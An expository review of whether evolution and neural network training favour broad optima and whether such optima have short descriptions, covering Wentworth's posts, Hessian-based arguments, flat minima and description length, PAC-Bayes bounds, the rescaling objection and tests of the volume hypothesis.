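# Do selection processes favour broad optima, and are broad optima compressed?

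## Wentworth's claim and the first arguments for it

Natural selection and the training of a neural network are both selection processes, because each searches a very large set of possible designs for ones that score well on some measure. Natural selection searches over genomes for high reproductive fitness. Training searches over a network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, for settings with a low loss, which is a score for the network's errors. All the possible settings of the weights make up the parameter space. The loss can be pictured as a landscape over that space, with good designs at the bottoms of the valleys. Biologists usually draw this picture upside down, with good designs at fitness peaks.

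The basin around a minimum is the region where the loss stays within a stated tolerance of its lowest value. A broad optimum is one whose basin fills a large volume of parameter space. Small random changes to the parameters do little harm at a broad optimum but can ruin the design at a narrow one.

In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed that selection processes favour broad optima, and that breadth comes with several other properties, including information compression. The compression claim needs two premises. Selection must favour broad optima, and broad optima must have short descriptions, meaning that they can be specified in few bits under some stated code. Both premises must use the same sense of "broad". If evolution finds optima that are broad in one sense, and optima that are broad in another sense are compressible, it doesn't follow that evolution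 finds compressible optima.

### Two posts in 2021

The proposal is part of a research programme that Wentworth set out in *Selection Theorems* in September 2021. A selection theorem is a result about the kinds of agent that selection will produce across some broad class of environments. A theorem about a general property of optima, or of broad optima, would count even if it didn't mention the selection process.

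Most existing selection theorems concern optimality, showing that a system which doesn't behave like a certain type of agent does strictly worse than it could. On 1 October 2021, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth (who posts as johnswentworth) predicted that the important results would instead come from broad and robust optima. A broad optimum is insensitive to small changes in its parameters, so most small mutations reduce an organism's fitness only slightly. A robust optimum is insensitive to changes in its environment, so an organism's fitness does not fall sharply after a small but permanent change in its surroundings.

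Wentworth gave separate reasons to expect robustness and breadth. Real selection works from a finite number of samples of the environment, and the noise in those samples should favour robustness. Selection should also favour breadth, because natural selection cannot reach a design, however fit, if everything nearby in the space of mutations has low fitness. Wentworth thought the same was true of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step that lowers the loss.

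That argument works against an isolated spike surrounded by poor solutions, but it is a weaker reason to think that search favours the broader of two optima when it can reach both. Consider the losses x² and 100x², each with its minimum at zero. For any given tolerance, the basin of 100x² is ten times narrower. Yet gradient descent with small enough steps converges to zero from every starting point in both cases, so the two minima have the same basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there. Large steps or noise might still favour broad optima, but that needs separate evidence.

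The October post then connects breadth to modularity. A system is modular if its parts interact much more internally than with each other. Wentworth offered three arguments for the connection and called them "hand-wavy". He did not conclude that broad optima are compressed, and he mentioned compressibility only in a separate passage about the form an agent's goals might take.

The compression claim appears two months later, in Wentworth's December 2021 post *The Plan*. Wentworth describes broad optima as those "whose basins fill a lot of parameter/genome space", and lists four properties that informal arguments connect to broad and robust optima: modularity, good generalisation, information compression and goal-directedness. Wentworth concedes that those arguments have not been formalised well, and the post contains no argument for compression specifically. Wentworth also links the four properties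 to breadth and robustness jointly, so on this account compression might result more from robustness than from breadth.

The definition of "broad" also changes slightly between the two posts. The first post defines it by how much harm a typical mutation does, and the second by the volume of the basin. The difference matters for the most mathematical of the October arguments.

### The determinant argument

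Near a smooth minimum, a small displacement x raises the loss by about ½xᵀHx, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The points where the loss rises by less than a tolerance e form an ellipsoid. It extends a distance √(2e/λ) along each principal axis, where λ is the eigenvalue of H that gives the curvature along that axis. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of these distances, and the determinant of H is the product of its eigenvalues, so the volume is proportional to 1/√(det H).

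For two parameters, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the square of the off-diagonal entry. The off-diagonal entry is the interaction term, which measures how much changing one parameter alters the effect of changing the other. As Wentworth correctly noted in October, a stronger interaction means a smaller determinant. Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad peak, and so concluded that peaks are broadest when interactions are weak, which is roughly what modularity means.

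The volume formula gives the opposite result, that interaction makes the basin wider. If both diagonal entries are 1 and there is no interaction, the determinant is 1 and the basin is a circle of area 2πe, about 6.28e. With an interaction of 0.8, the determinant falls to 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the area grows to about 10.5e. The basin is now an ellipse, stretched along the direction in which one parameter rises while the other falls, because their effects largely cancel.

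A reader pointed this out in the comments using the case of a single parameter, where Wentworth's measure would imply that a larger second derivative means a broader peak, which is false. Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible that I made a sign error" and that the whole argument was exactly wrong. Wentworth had been contrasting a roundish peak that has a large volume with a long, narrow one that has a small volume. Wentworth added that the diagonal entries were perhaps the wrong things to keep fixed.

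A reader suggested repairing the argument by describing the peak with the inverse of the Hessian, which corresponds to the covariance matrix of a normal distribution. A large determinant of the inverse means a broad basin. If the diagonal of the inverse is held at 1 and the off-diagonal entry is raised from 0 to 0.8, the area drops from 6.28e to about 3.8e, so the independent case is broader. This holds in any number of dimensions, because among positive-definite matrices with a given diagonal, the determinant is largest when every off-diagonal entry is zero. For the same reason, the independent case is the narrowest when the diagonal of H is fixed instead.

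The effect of interaction on breadth depends on what the comparison holds fixed. One could fix the diagonal entries of H, which determine how far each parameter can move before the loss passes the tolerance when the others are frozen, or the diagonal entries of the inverse, which determine how far it can move when the others are free to compensate. One could also fix the eigenvalues, in which case interaction makes no difference, since it only rotates the ellipse. On the October definition of breadth, the harm from a typical small mutation, the average damage depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which in the worked example is 2 with or without the interaction. Nobody in the exchange gave a reason, based on how selection works, for preferring one comparison to another, so the determinant argument does not yet favour either modular or tangled designs.

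### Free parameters inside modules

Wentworth's other October arguments do not use the determinant. Suppose a system consists of subsystems with narrow interfaces between them, and many parameters affect only one subsystem each. If a subsystem has more parameters than its interface has dimensions, there should be many ways to change its internals without changing the interface, and therefore without changing the behaviour of the whole system. Each is a flat direction in parameter space. Wentworth also offered an argument, labelled "more questionable", that a single mutation in a modular system usually damages only one module, so a system that can survive the loss of one module will usually lose little performance.

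Wentworth was still using the argument from free insides in July 2022, when he gave it in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* as the intuitive story behind a project then under way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a completely undivided network is one big module, so its insides can also vary while its outward behaviour stays the same. The argument does not show that such a network has less freedom than a network with two modules.

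One reply held that a single module does not count as modularity, which is true but misses the point. Another participant restated the point, saying that someone would have to show that two modules with n/2 parameters each together have more freedom than one module with n parameters. They seem at first to have less, since the network now has to get something right in two places.

For example, suppose a network has 200 parameters and has to produce one correct number on each of 20 training inputs. In general, that imposes 20 conditions and leaves 180 free directions. Now suppose the network consists of two modules of 100 parameters each, and the upstream module passes three numbers to the downstream one. Keeping the interface fixed on all 20 inputs imposes 60 conditions upstream, and keeping the final output correct imposes 20 downstream, which leaves 120 free directions. But the general count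 still applies, so the modular network has at least 180. The 120 directions in the argument from modules are only some of the freedom that every network of that size has.

Even if modularity makes peaks broad, it does not follow that broad peaks are modular, unless modularity is the main way for a peak to become broad. Biology may not fit the argument either. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Wentworth's October post, observed that the genes that lay out an animal's body seem to allow large but viable changes from small mutations, such as whole extra body segments, whereas in Wentworth's argument modules absorb mutations without visible effect.

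A team formed through AI Safety Camp 2022, a volunteer research programme, took up the question with Wentworth as mentor (McDougall 2022, *Selection Theorems*). That June the team wrote that its experiments on simple networks seemed to support the idea that modular solutions are broader, and asked others to replicate them. Modularity was hard to measure, however. In Filan's 2022 interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth thought that researchers did not yet have the right language for it. The usual measures treat a network as a graph and look for clusters of connections, but the property of interest is how information flows between subsystems. Wentworth expected that a theorem built on the wrong definition would need a lot of assumptions and prove little.

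### What makes a basin flat

In the thread on Byrnes's objection, the participant who had restated it suggested a different way for a network to reach a broad optimum, by discarding any information about its input that it does not need. Vivek Hebbar had worked out a version of this idea in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (May 2022).

Hebbar considered a network with N parameters that outputs a single number and is trained on k inputs. The parameter settings that produce a given set of outputs on all k inputs form a surface, which Hebbar called a behaviour manifold. When the outputs are all correct, every point on the surface is a perfect solution. These surfaces generally extend to infinity and have infinite volume, so Hebbar compared their dimensions instead.

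For each input, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each parameter changes. Moving along the surface changes no output, so every direction within the surface is perpendicular to all k gradients. If the gradients span a space of dimension r, the surface has dimension at most N − r. This r is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the gradients. It is at most k, and it is less than k only when some gradient is a linear combination of the others.

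Hebbar attributed this overlap between gradients to the early merging of inputs. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the network treats them identically from there on, so their gradients can differ only in the components from earlier layers. The earlier the inputs merge, the fewer of those components there are.

Hebbar illustrated the case of three parameters and two inputs. The solutions form lines when the gradients for the two inputs point in different directions, and can form planes when the gradients are parallel. Both cases occur in a tiny network with parameters a, b and c that outputs b·max(0, ax) + c on input x. The two inputs are −1 and −2, and the correct output is 5 for both.

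- If a is positive, ax is negative for both inputs and the hidden unit outputs zero each time. The network has merged the inputs. Its output is simply c, so c must be 5 while a and b are free. Both gradients equal (0, 0, 1), the rank is 1, and the solutions form a two-dimensional sheet.
- If a is −1, the hidden unit outputs 1 and 2, and the network still distinguishes the inputs. Its outputs are b + c and 2b + c, which both equal 5 only when b is 0 and c is 5. The gradients are (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1), the rank is 2, and the solutions form a line along which only a varies.

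Both kinds of solution fit the data perfectly, but the one that immediately drops the useless distinction has the extra flat direction. The example also shows that the mechanism is limited, because a network can merge inputs without penalty only when they share a correct answer.

It is unclear how much this supports the compression claim. "Information loss" here means that the network stops distinguishing some training inputs, which does not imply that its weights can be described in fewer bits. Hebbar stated that the relation to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, was unknown. Hebbar also assumed that higher-dimensional solution surfaces would attract more of the search, which restates the premise that selection favours broad optima. Early tests on very small networks gave this assumption little support.

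As one reader of Hebbar's post pointed out, the volume also depends on how steep the non-flat directions are, which counting dimensions ignores. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) included steepness in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*. They calculated the Hessian for a network that fits its training data perfectly. Up to a constant factor, the entry for parameters j and k is the sum, over all training inputs, of the product of the output's derivatives with respect to j and k.

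They read each of these derivatives, regarded as a function of the input, as a "feature" of the network. Their example is the function θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose features are the constant 1, x and cos x. The Hessian then contains the inner products of the features, which measure how large they are and how much they overlap. Its eigenvectors pick out combinations of features that do not overlap at all, and its eigenvalues measure the size of those combinations. Few features, or small ones, mean a broad basin. If every training input happened to be a multiple of 2π, for instance, cos x would always equal 1 and would duplicate the constant feature. Raising θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount would then change nothing, and one eigenvalue would be zero. (A zero eigenvalue also makes the determinant zero and the volume formula infinite, so the formula fails at degenerate minima like this one.)

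McDougall and colleagues suggested that the kind of complexity that governs breadth is the number of independent features on the training data. This is the closest any of this work comes to the compression premise, but a feature count is not a description length, because no one has specified a code that turns few features into few bits. In the comments, Bushnaq called the mathematics a suggestive hint and thought the group was far from being able to make concrete claims about selection.

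Spencer Becker-Kahn, a mathematician by background, criticised both posts, mainly for containing very little about neural networks. Hebbar's central result is a standard fact that holds for almost any smooth function and is close to the implicit function theorem. Becker-Kahn doubted that a substantial discovery about deep learning could come from premises that use nothing about layers, initialisation or gradient descent. The counting also requires more parameters than training constraints, and networks often have fewer parameters than constraints.

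Becker-Kahn also argued that the formula for the Hessian depends on using squared error. With another loss function, that function's second derivatives appear between the two sets of gradients. Hebbar replied that for most standard losses the rank stays the same at a perfect fit, and Becker-Kahn later told Bushnaq that the point mattered less than it had first seemed. The requirement of a perfect fit is more restrictive. At a minimum where some error remains, the Hessian can include a further term involving the network's second derivatives, so the gradients alone may no longer determine the curvature.

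Becker-Kahn criticised the interpretation in both posts. He found no clear definition of "feature" in the post by McDougall and colleagues, and thought the cosine example contrived, because its output is linear in the parameters and so its derivatives do not depend on them. Bushnaq answered that a feature is a function from the network's input to the activation of some neurons or a combination of neurons. That is a recognisable definition, but it does not explain why derivatives with respect to single parameters should count as features. On Hebbar's post, Becker-Kahn accepted that discarding information early can lower the rank, but saw no argument that low rank indicates discarded information. Defining information loss as low rank would make this true by definition, and the theory would then not connect two separate phenomena. Hebbar answered that "indicates" had meant only "strongly suggests",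 and asked what else might cause low rank. Hebbar later conceded that the post had not held up well, and no longer believed that its exact claim about rank applied to practical networks. Hebbar thought it might still be possible to rescue a looser version, with a small determinant in place of low rank, but doubted its value.

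## Flat minima and short descriptions

The idea that broad optima have short descriptions is much older than Wentworth's posts. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a training method based on it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and developed the argument further in *Flat Minima* (1997). They relied on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data minimises the total length of the descriptions of the model and its errors. Hinton and van Camp had already applied the principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993).

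Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argue that a weight that tolerates more error can be specified with fewer digits. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −8 and 8, and the loss stays acceptable if the weight is off by up to 1/8. The range then divides into 64 intervals of width 1/4, and it takes 6 bits to specify one of them. If the weight can be off by up to 1, there are 8 intervals of width 2, and 3 bits are enough.

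The bits for separate weights add up, so the cost for a whole network is the logarithm of a ratio of volumes:

description length = log₂(total volume of parameter space / volume of the acceptable region)

Each doubling of the acceptable region shortens the description by one bit. Ideally that region would be the whole basin, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the largest box around the solution that fits inside the basin with its edges parallel to the weight axes, because a box is easier to compute. The choice matters when parameters interact. In the earlier example with two parameters of curvature 1, an interaction of 0.8 enlarged the basin from 6.28e to about 10.5e, which shortens the description by 0.7 bits if the region is the whole basin. But the interaction also tilts the basin, so the largest box inside it shrinks from 4e to about 2.2e, which lengthens the description by 0.8 bits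 if the region is the box.

Besides flatness, they required the solution to be equally flat for every weight, so that moving any weight to the edge of its tolerance would change the network's output by the same amount. They argued that, for a box of given volume, this minimises the expected length of the description of its centre. Without this requirement, their method would have been ordinary sensitivity reduction. To get from short descriptions to good performance on new data, they also assumed that minima of the training error lie close to good solutions of the real task, and that the real task does not require every weight to be exact.

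They tested the method on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27% error. Ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained for flatness ended at most 0.25 points above it. The flat networks had also effectively switched off all but one of their hidden units, so they were simpler. But the training method explicitly penalised description length, so the result does not show that broad optima are simpler when training does not reward short descriptions.

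### Two senses of compression

In 2022, participants in a research sprint under Wentworth spent eight days trying to make the compression argument more precise. Their report, *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, opens with the informal version. A network that memorises data has to store the information in its weights. If it compresses the data, it needs fewer weights to store them, so more weights are free to vary and the basin is broad. This argument is that compression leads to broad basins, but the compression premise requires the converse, that broad basins imply compression.

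The sprint authors then distinguished two meanings of "compression". The first is the length of the shortest program that computes a particular function. The second, which they called "vagueness", is how much a description can leave out because any member of a large set will do. Basin volume measures vagueness directly, since a larger basin leaves more of the weights' digits unspecified.

The vagueness allowed in a network's weights does not determine how short a program can produce the network. Suppose a network works only if one of its weights equals π to within 10⁻³⁰. Specifying that weight within a range from −8 to 8 takes about 103 bits, yet a short program can compute π to any number of digits. Now suppose an architecture contains a fixed table of a million random bits and reads its outputs from the table whatever its weights are. Every setting of the weights works equally well, so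 the basin fills the whole space. The description then takes no bits, because the code describes only the weights and leaves out the table, which no short program could produce.

The link between the two senses is a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing any data. Every prior corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted it as an advantage that their method needed no "good" prior, but measuring a region by its volume already treats equal volumes of weight space as equally probable. Because the architecture determines which function each setting of the weights computes, this prior also gives every function a probability, equal to the share of weight space that computes it. A function therefore has a short description exactly when a large share of weight space computes it.

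The argument is partly circular because it defines a short description using the network's own implicit prior. The sprint authors conceded that this makes it "kind of a vacuous argument". A non-circular argument would have to show that the functions which fill a lot of weight space also have short programs in a language chosen independently of the network. The sprint authors expected something like this to be true, but they did not prove it. They conjectured that the implicit prior is roughly uniform over weights not too far from the starting point, and that the architecture turns it into a very uneven prior over functions, in which smooth and simple functions dominate the broad basins.

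### The same quantity in a generalisation bound

The sprint authors thought they had the right measure of compression partly because it also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds. These are theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They compare a prior P over weights with a posterior Q, the distribution of weights that training might produce from the data. In a standard form, for errors between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

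average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. If P is uniform over a space of volume V, and Q is uniform over a basin of volume v, then Q/P equals V/v everywhere in the basin. The divergence is therefore ln(V/v), which is the same description length measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

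In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) connects the divergence to coding through the older "bits back" argument. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a network's weights to high precision, and any weights in the basin will do. The sender can use the choice of weights to encode a second message, which the receiver recovers from them. Subtracting the bits in that message leaves only the bits needed to specify the basin.

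Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proved a bound of this kind for a single network instead of an average over many. The Gibbs algorithm picks weights at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as training error rises. Maurer's bound depends on the prior volume of all the networks whose training error is similar or lower. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with 10,000 training examples and a test error of 1%, Maurer estimated that the bound would require this volume to be about e⁻¹⁰⁰ of the whole, which corresponds to about 144 bits. Nobody has measured the actual volume, and so small a fraction could not be found by sampling weights at random. The bound also adds up the volume of every basin with low enough error, so it gives no reason to think that a particular broad optimum generalises better than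 a narrow one beside it.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that most definitions of flatness depend on how a network represents its function. Their main argument uses networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive number, and dividing the weights out of it by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged but alters the curvature of the loss.

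Suppose a single unit has one weight in and one weight out, and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and compute the same function. At any zero-loss point, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of zero, along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and one of 2(w₁² + w₂²). The largest curvature is therefore 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Curvature alone can't tell us how simple a function is, because it differs between these points even though the function is the same.

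The bit count is less vulnerable to rescaling in this example. With a loss tolerance of 0.01, either weight can move by 0.1 on its own at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), w₁ can move by 1 and w₂ by only 0.01, so w₁ needs one digit fewer and w₂ one digit more. The product of the two tolerances is 0.01 in both cases. But the changes cancel only if the unit has as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. For a unit with 100 weights in and one out, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one multiplies the volume of a region around the solution by 2⁹⁹. That appears to save 99 bits without changing the function.

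Measuring the whole basin has a different problem, because its volume can be infinite. The points with a loss below 0.01 form a band along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The band contains both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so they share a basin and cannot differ in its volume, but the band is endless and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has a basin of infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. By this measure, all such minima are equally broad, and the ratio of volumes in the description length is meaningless.

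A fixed prior over the weights removes the infinity. If the prior falls off quickly for large weights, the distant parts of the band contribute very little. Maurer extends the reply to arbitrary changes of coordinates by arguing that anyone who changes the coordinates must also transform the prior, which leaves each basin's prior volume unchanged. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that changing the parameters can alter flatness but not KL divergence. Their objection therefore weakens the case for measuring breadth by curvature more than the case for description length. Still, the reply requires a choice of prior, so it leads back to the problem that the sprint team could not solve.

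Other researchers have sought measures of flatness that rescaling cannot change. Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies the curvature in one layer by a measure of the size of that layer's weights. In the example above, w₁² times the curvature along w₁ is 2 at both points. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, instead treats all the settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measures curvature on the space of those points. Miyagawa proved that if stochastic gradient descent is stable around a perfect fit, the curvature on that space, summed over all directions, is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. Low curvature limits how sharply the output responds to the input, which, with further assumptions about the data, limits the error on new examples. In a check of the theorem on a very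 small network, with 10 hidden units and 25 examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied the curvature bound. The measure still depends on how distance is defined on the new space.

### Whether flat minima generalise

Most later work has tested whether flat minima generalise, which is only indirect evidence about compression. PAC-Bayes bounds show that a short description implies good generalisation, but they don't show the converse. The bounds depend on the divergence relative to the number of examples. With a divergence of 1,000, the bound is useless for 100 examples, but for ten million it limits the generalisation gap to less than one percentage point. A network with a long description can therefore generalise well if it is trained on enough data. The studies also measure curvature, often in a single layer, and none measures the length of the shortest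 program that could compute the trained network's function.

A flat minimum can also generalise badly. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, constructed an example in convex optimisation, where the loss has no separate valleys. Each of n training examples is a random string of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, and the loss penalises weight on any coordinate where the example has a one. With 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, there is about a 63% chance that some coordinate is zero in every example. The training examples then don't penalise weight on that coordinate, but half of all new examples will. The training loss is exactly zero within a fixed distance of this bad solution, so the minimum is very flat. The same problem also has a sharp minimum that does as well as possible on new data.

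Schliserman and colleagues also proved that a training method designed to find flat minima can end at one that generalises poorly, in a setting where ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), a popular approximation to that method, can converge to a sharp minimum. These are worst cases that need particular step sizes and a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the number of examples. The first construction also has flat minima that generalise well, and it is a weaker counterexample to the description-length argument than to the claim that flat minima generalise well. In 1,025 dimensions, a ball of radius one half fills only 2⁻¹⁰²⁵ of a unit ball, so a minimum can be flat by this definition and still take about a thousand bits to locate.

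For a more natural class of problems, flatness remains linked to generalisation after rescaling. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer on normally distributed inputs, where the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input. They compared networks after rescaling each to its flattest equivalent form, which in the two-weight example is (1, 1). One class of networks fits the training data perfectly but generalises badly, because its hidden weights point away from the directions that matter. With ReLUs and n examples, even the flattest rescaling of these networks is sharper than the flattest possible fit by a factor of at least about √n. If the labels have little noise and a small enough network can closely approximate the true function, the flattest fits all generalise.

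Vardhan and colleagues checked this with 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. The flattest solution generalised in every test where the output was a sum over several directions, and in every one-direction test except the ReLU case. They also argued that the convex counterexample depends on its discrete data, since normally distributed inputs practically never have a coordinate that is zero in every example. But their theorem covers only the very flattest solutions, and an ordinary flat minimum could still be a bad one.

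Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied flatness during grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with half the data held back, and averaged the results over three runs. Curvature, measured by relative flatness, stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply at about the time it began to generalise. The timing could be a coincidence, so they also trained networks with a penalty on flat solutions. This delayed generalisation even in image and language models that do not normally grok. They concluded that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation, but not sufficient, since the network's features must also represent new data well. Delayed generalisation is weaker evidence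 that flatness is necessary than a failure to generalise would be.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used the same measure to compare training methods and found the opposite pattern, which they report in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained image classifiers under six conditions with ten random seeds each. For each seed, all six conditions had the same initial weights and data order. The results for ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 dataset were as follows. A higher relative flatness score means a sharper minimum, and training accuracy is test accuracy plus the reported gap.

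| Training condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 59.8 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 88.8 |
| Data augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues proposed that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks to separate two concentric circles of points. As they moved the circles closer together, the minima became sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. On this view, a sharp minimum may have a longer description, but the network needs the extra bits to do the task.

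Overconfidence may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern in the table. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) gives an exact formula for curvature in the last layers of a common type of image network. The formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to a class. This factor falls about a hundredfold as the network's confidence rises from 99% to 99.99%, so an overconfident network can look flat even if it has overfitted. The baseline networks were much more overconfident than those trained with augmentation and SAM, which may account for some of the very large difference in their scores. Taleghani and colleagues still found that flatter networks generalised better across the image networks they tested. Relative flatness may therefore track generalisation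 within one training run, or among similar networks, without being a fair way to compare networks trained by different methods.

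## Whether training and evolution find broad optima

The compression claim also depends on selection favouring broad optima. Wentworth's October argument that it does was about which designs a search can reach, so it concerns the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a search reaches a given optimum. The arguments from description length concern the basin, the region of low loss around an optimum. A minimum can have a large basin but a small basin of attraction.

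Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied a ring of identical oscillators, each of which shifts its phase towards those of its two neighbours. The ring settles into a pattern in which the phase makes a whole number of twists around it, or none if all the oscillators are in phase. This motion is gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, on an energy equal to minus the sum of the cosines of the phase differences between neighbours, so the stable patterns are minima of a loss. In a pattern with q twists among n oscillators, every curvature is cos(2πq/n) times its value in the in-phase state. With 83 oscillators and six twists, that factor is about 0.9. Each of the 82 directions in which the energy changes is slightly flatter, and together they make the basin about 80 times as large as the in-phase state's.

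From random starting phases, however, the ring reaches the six-twist pattern only about 0.03% of the time, and it most often ends in the in-phase state. The six-twist pattern has the smaller basin of attraction even though it is the broader optimum. The two optima are not equally good, though, because the in-phase state has the lowest energy.

Zhang and Strogatz also found that nearly all the volume of a basin of attraction lies far from its attractor. They moved away from each pattern in 1,000 random directions until the ring no longer returned to it, and used the average distance to draw a box around the pattern. Together, the boxes for all 41 stable patterns filled at most about 10⁻³⁴ of the space. The rest of each basin consists of long "tentacles", which a straight line from the pattern can leave and re-enter. If every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the space, filling the space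 would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵, far more than the ring's 41. A neural network may have far more minima than this ring, so the counting argument may not apply to training. Even so, measurements close to a minimum cannot establish how often training will end there.

### Trained networks and random guesses

Under the volume hypothesis, training tends to find minima in proportion to the volume of their basins. Researchers have tested this by comparing trained networks with networks found by "guess and check", which draws weights at random until a network fits the training data. Guess and check finds each kind of solution exactly in proportion to its volume, as measured by the distribution the weights are drawn from. If trained networks generalise better than guessed ones, volume alone does not explain which solutions training finds. Equal accuracy would fit the hypothesis but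 would not prove it, because two different sets of solutions can have the same average accuracy.

Early results favoured the hypothesis. In a 2021 study, which Mingard (2025) recounts in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Guessing could never fit so many images, so they approximated it by treating the network as infinitely wide. They drew about 100,000 samples from training and as many from the approximation, and recorded how each sample classified 100 test images. The same set of answers, with one mistake, made up about half the samples from each method, and the average error rates were 1.88% and 1.61%. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues used guess and check without this approximation on small problems. They concluded that good generalisation comes mainly from the network's architecture, and only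 secondarily from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that conclusion to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from −1 to 1. With weights that large, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, and training practically stops. On a task with 16 training images of zeros and sevens, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from these starting weights, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these networks leaves their classifications unchanged. Widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to guessing, while deepening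 them harmed both.

There is now a proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent, for a simplified kind of network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where the network reconstructs a matrix from too few measurements by writing it as a product of weight matrices. The true matrix has low rank, so it can be specified with far fewer numbers than it has entries. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well on such problems. But Alexander and colleagues also proved that, for a network without nonlinearities and with suitably normalised weights, guess and check generalises perfectly as depth tends to infinity.

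Gradient descent may succeed here because of the path it takes. The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "greedy low-rank bias" in networks of this type. These networks learn the largest components of the task first, and the bias is stronger when the starting weights are small. Training can therefore reach a simple solution before it builds the components of a complicated one. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but a rank-two matrix of that size can be written as the product of two matrices with 400 entries in total. A low-rank solution is compressed in this sense, and training can reach it even if it doesn't have the larger basin.

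The amount of training data also matters. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes with much larger training sets and often found that typical solutions generalised at least as well as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested sizes in between, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy with a random walk that increasingly avoids combinations it has visited often. For their basic network on the MNIST digits, SGD's lead over random sampling fell from 27.4 percentage points with 30 examples to 11.7 with 300 and 6.7 with 600.

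Pakman and colleagues concluded that volume matters more as data increase, but their numbers support this less clearly than that example suggests. SGD's lead over random solutions shrank between 30 and 300 examples in all six combinations of network and dataset, but grew slightly between 300 and 600 in three of them. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. For the widest network on MNIST, with 30 examples, random solutions made 1.65 times as many errors as SGD, and with 600 they made 1.8 times as many.

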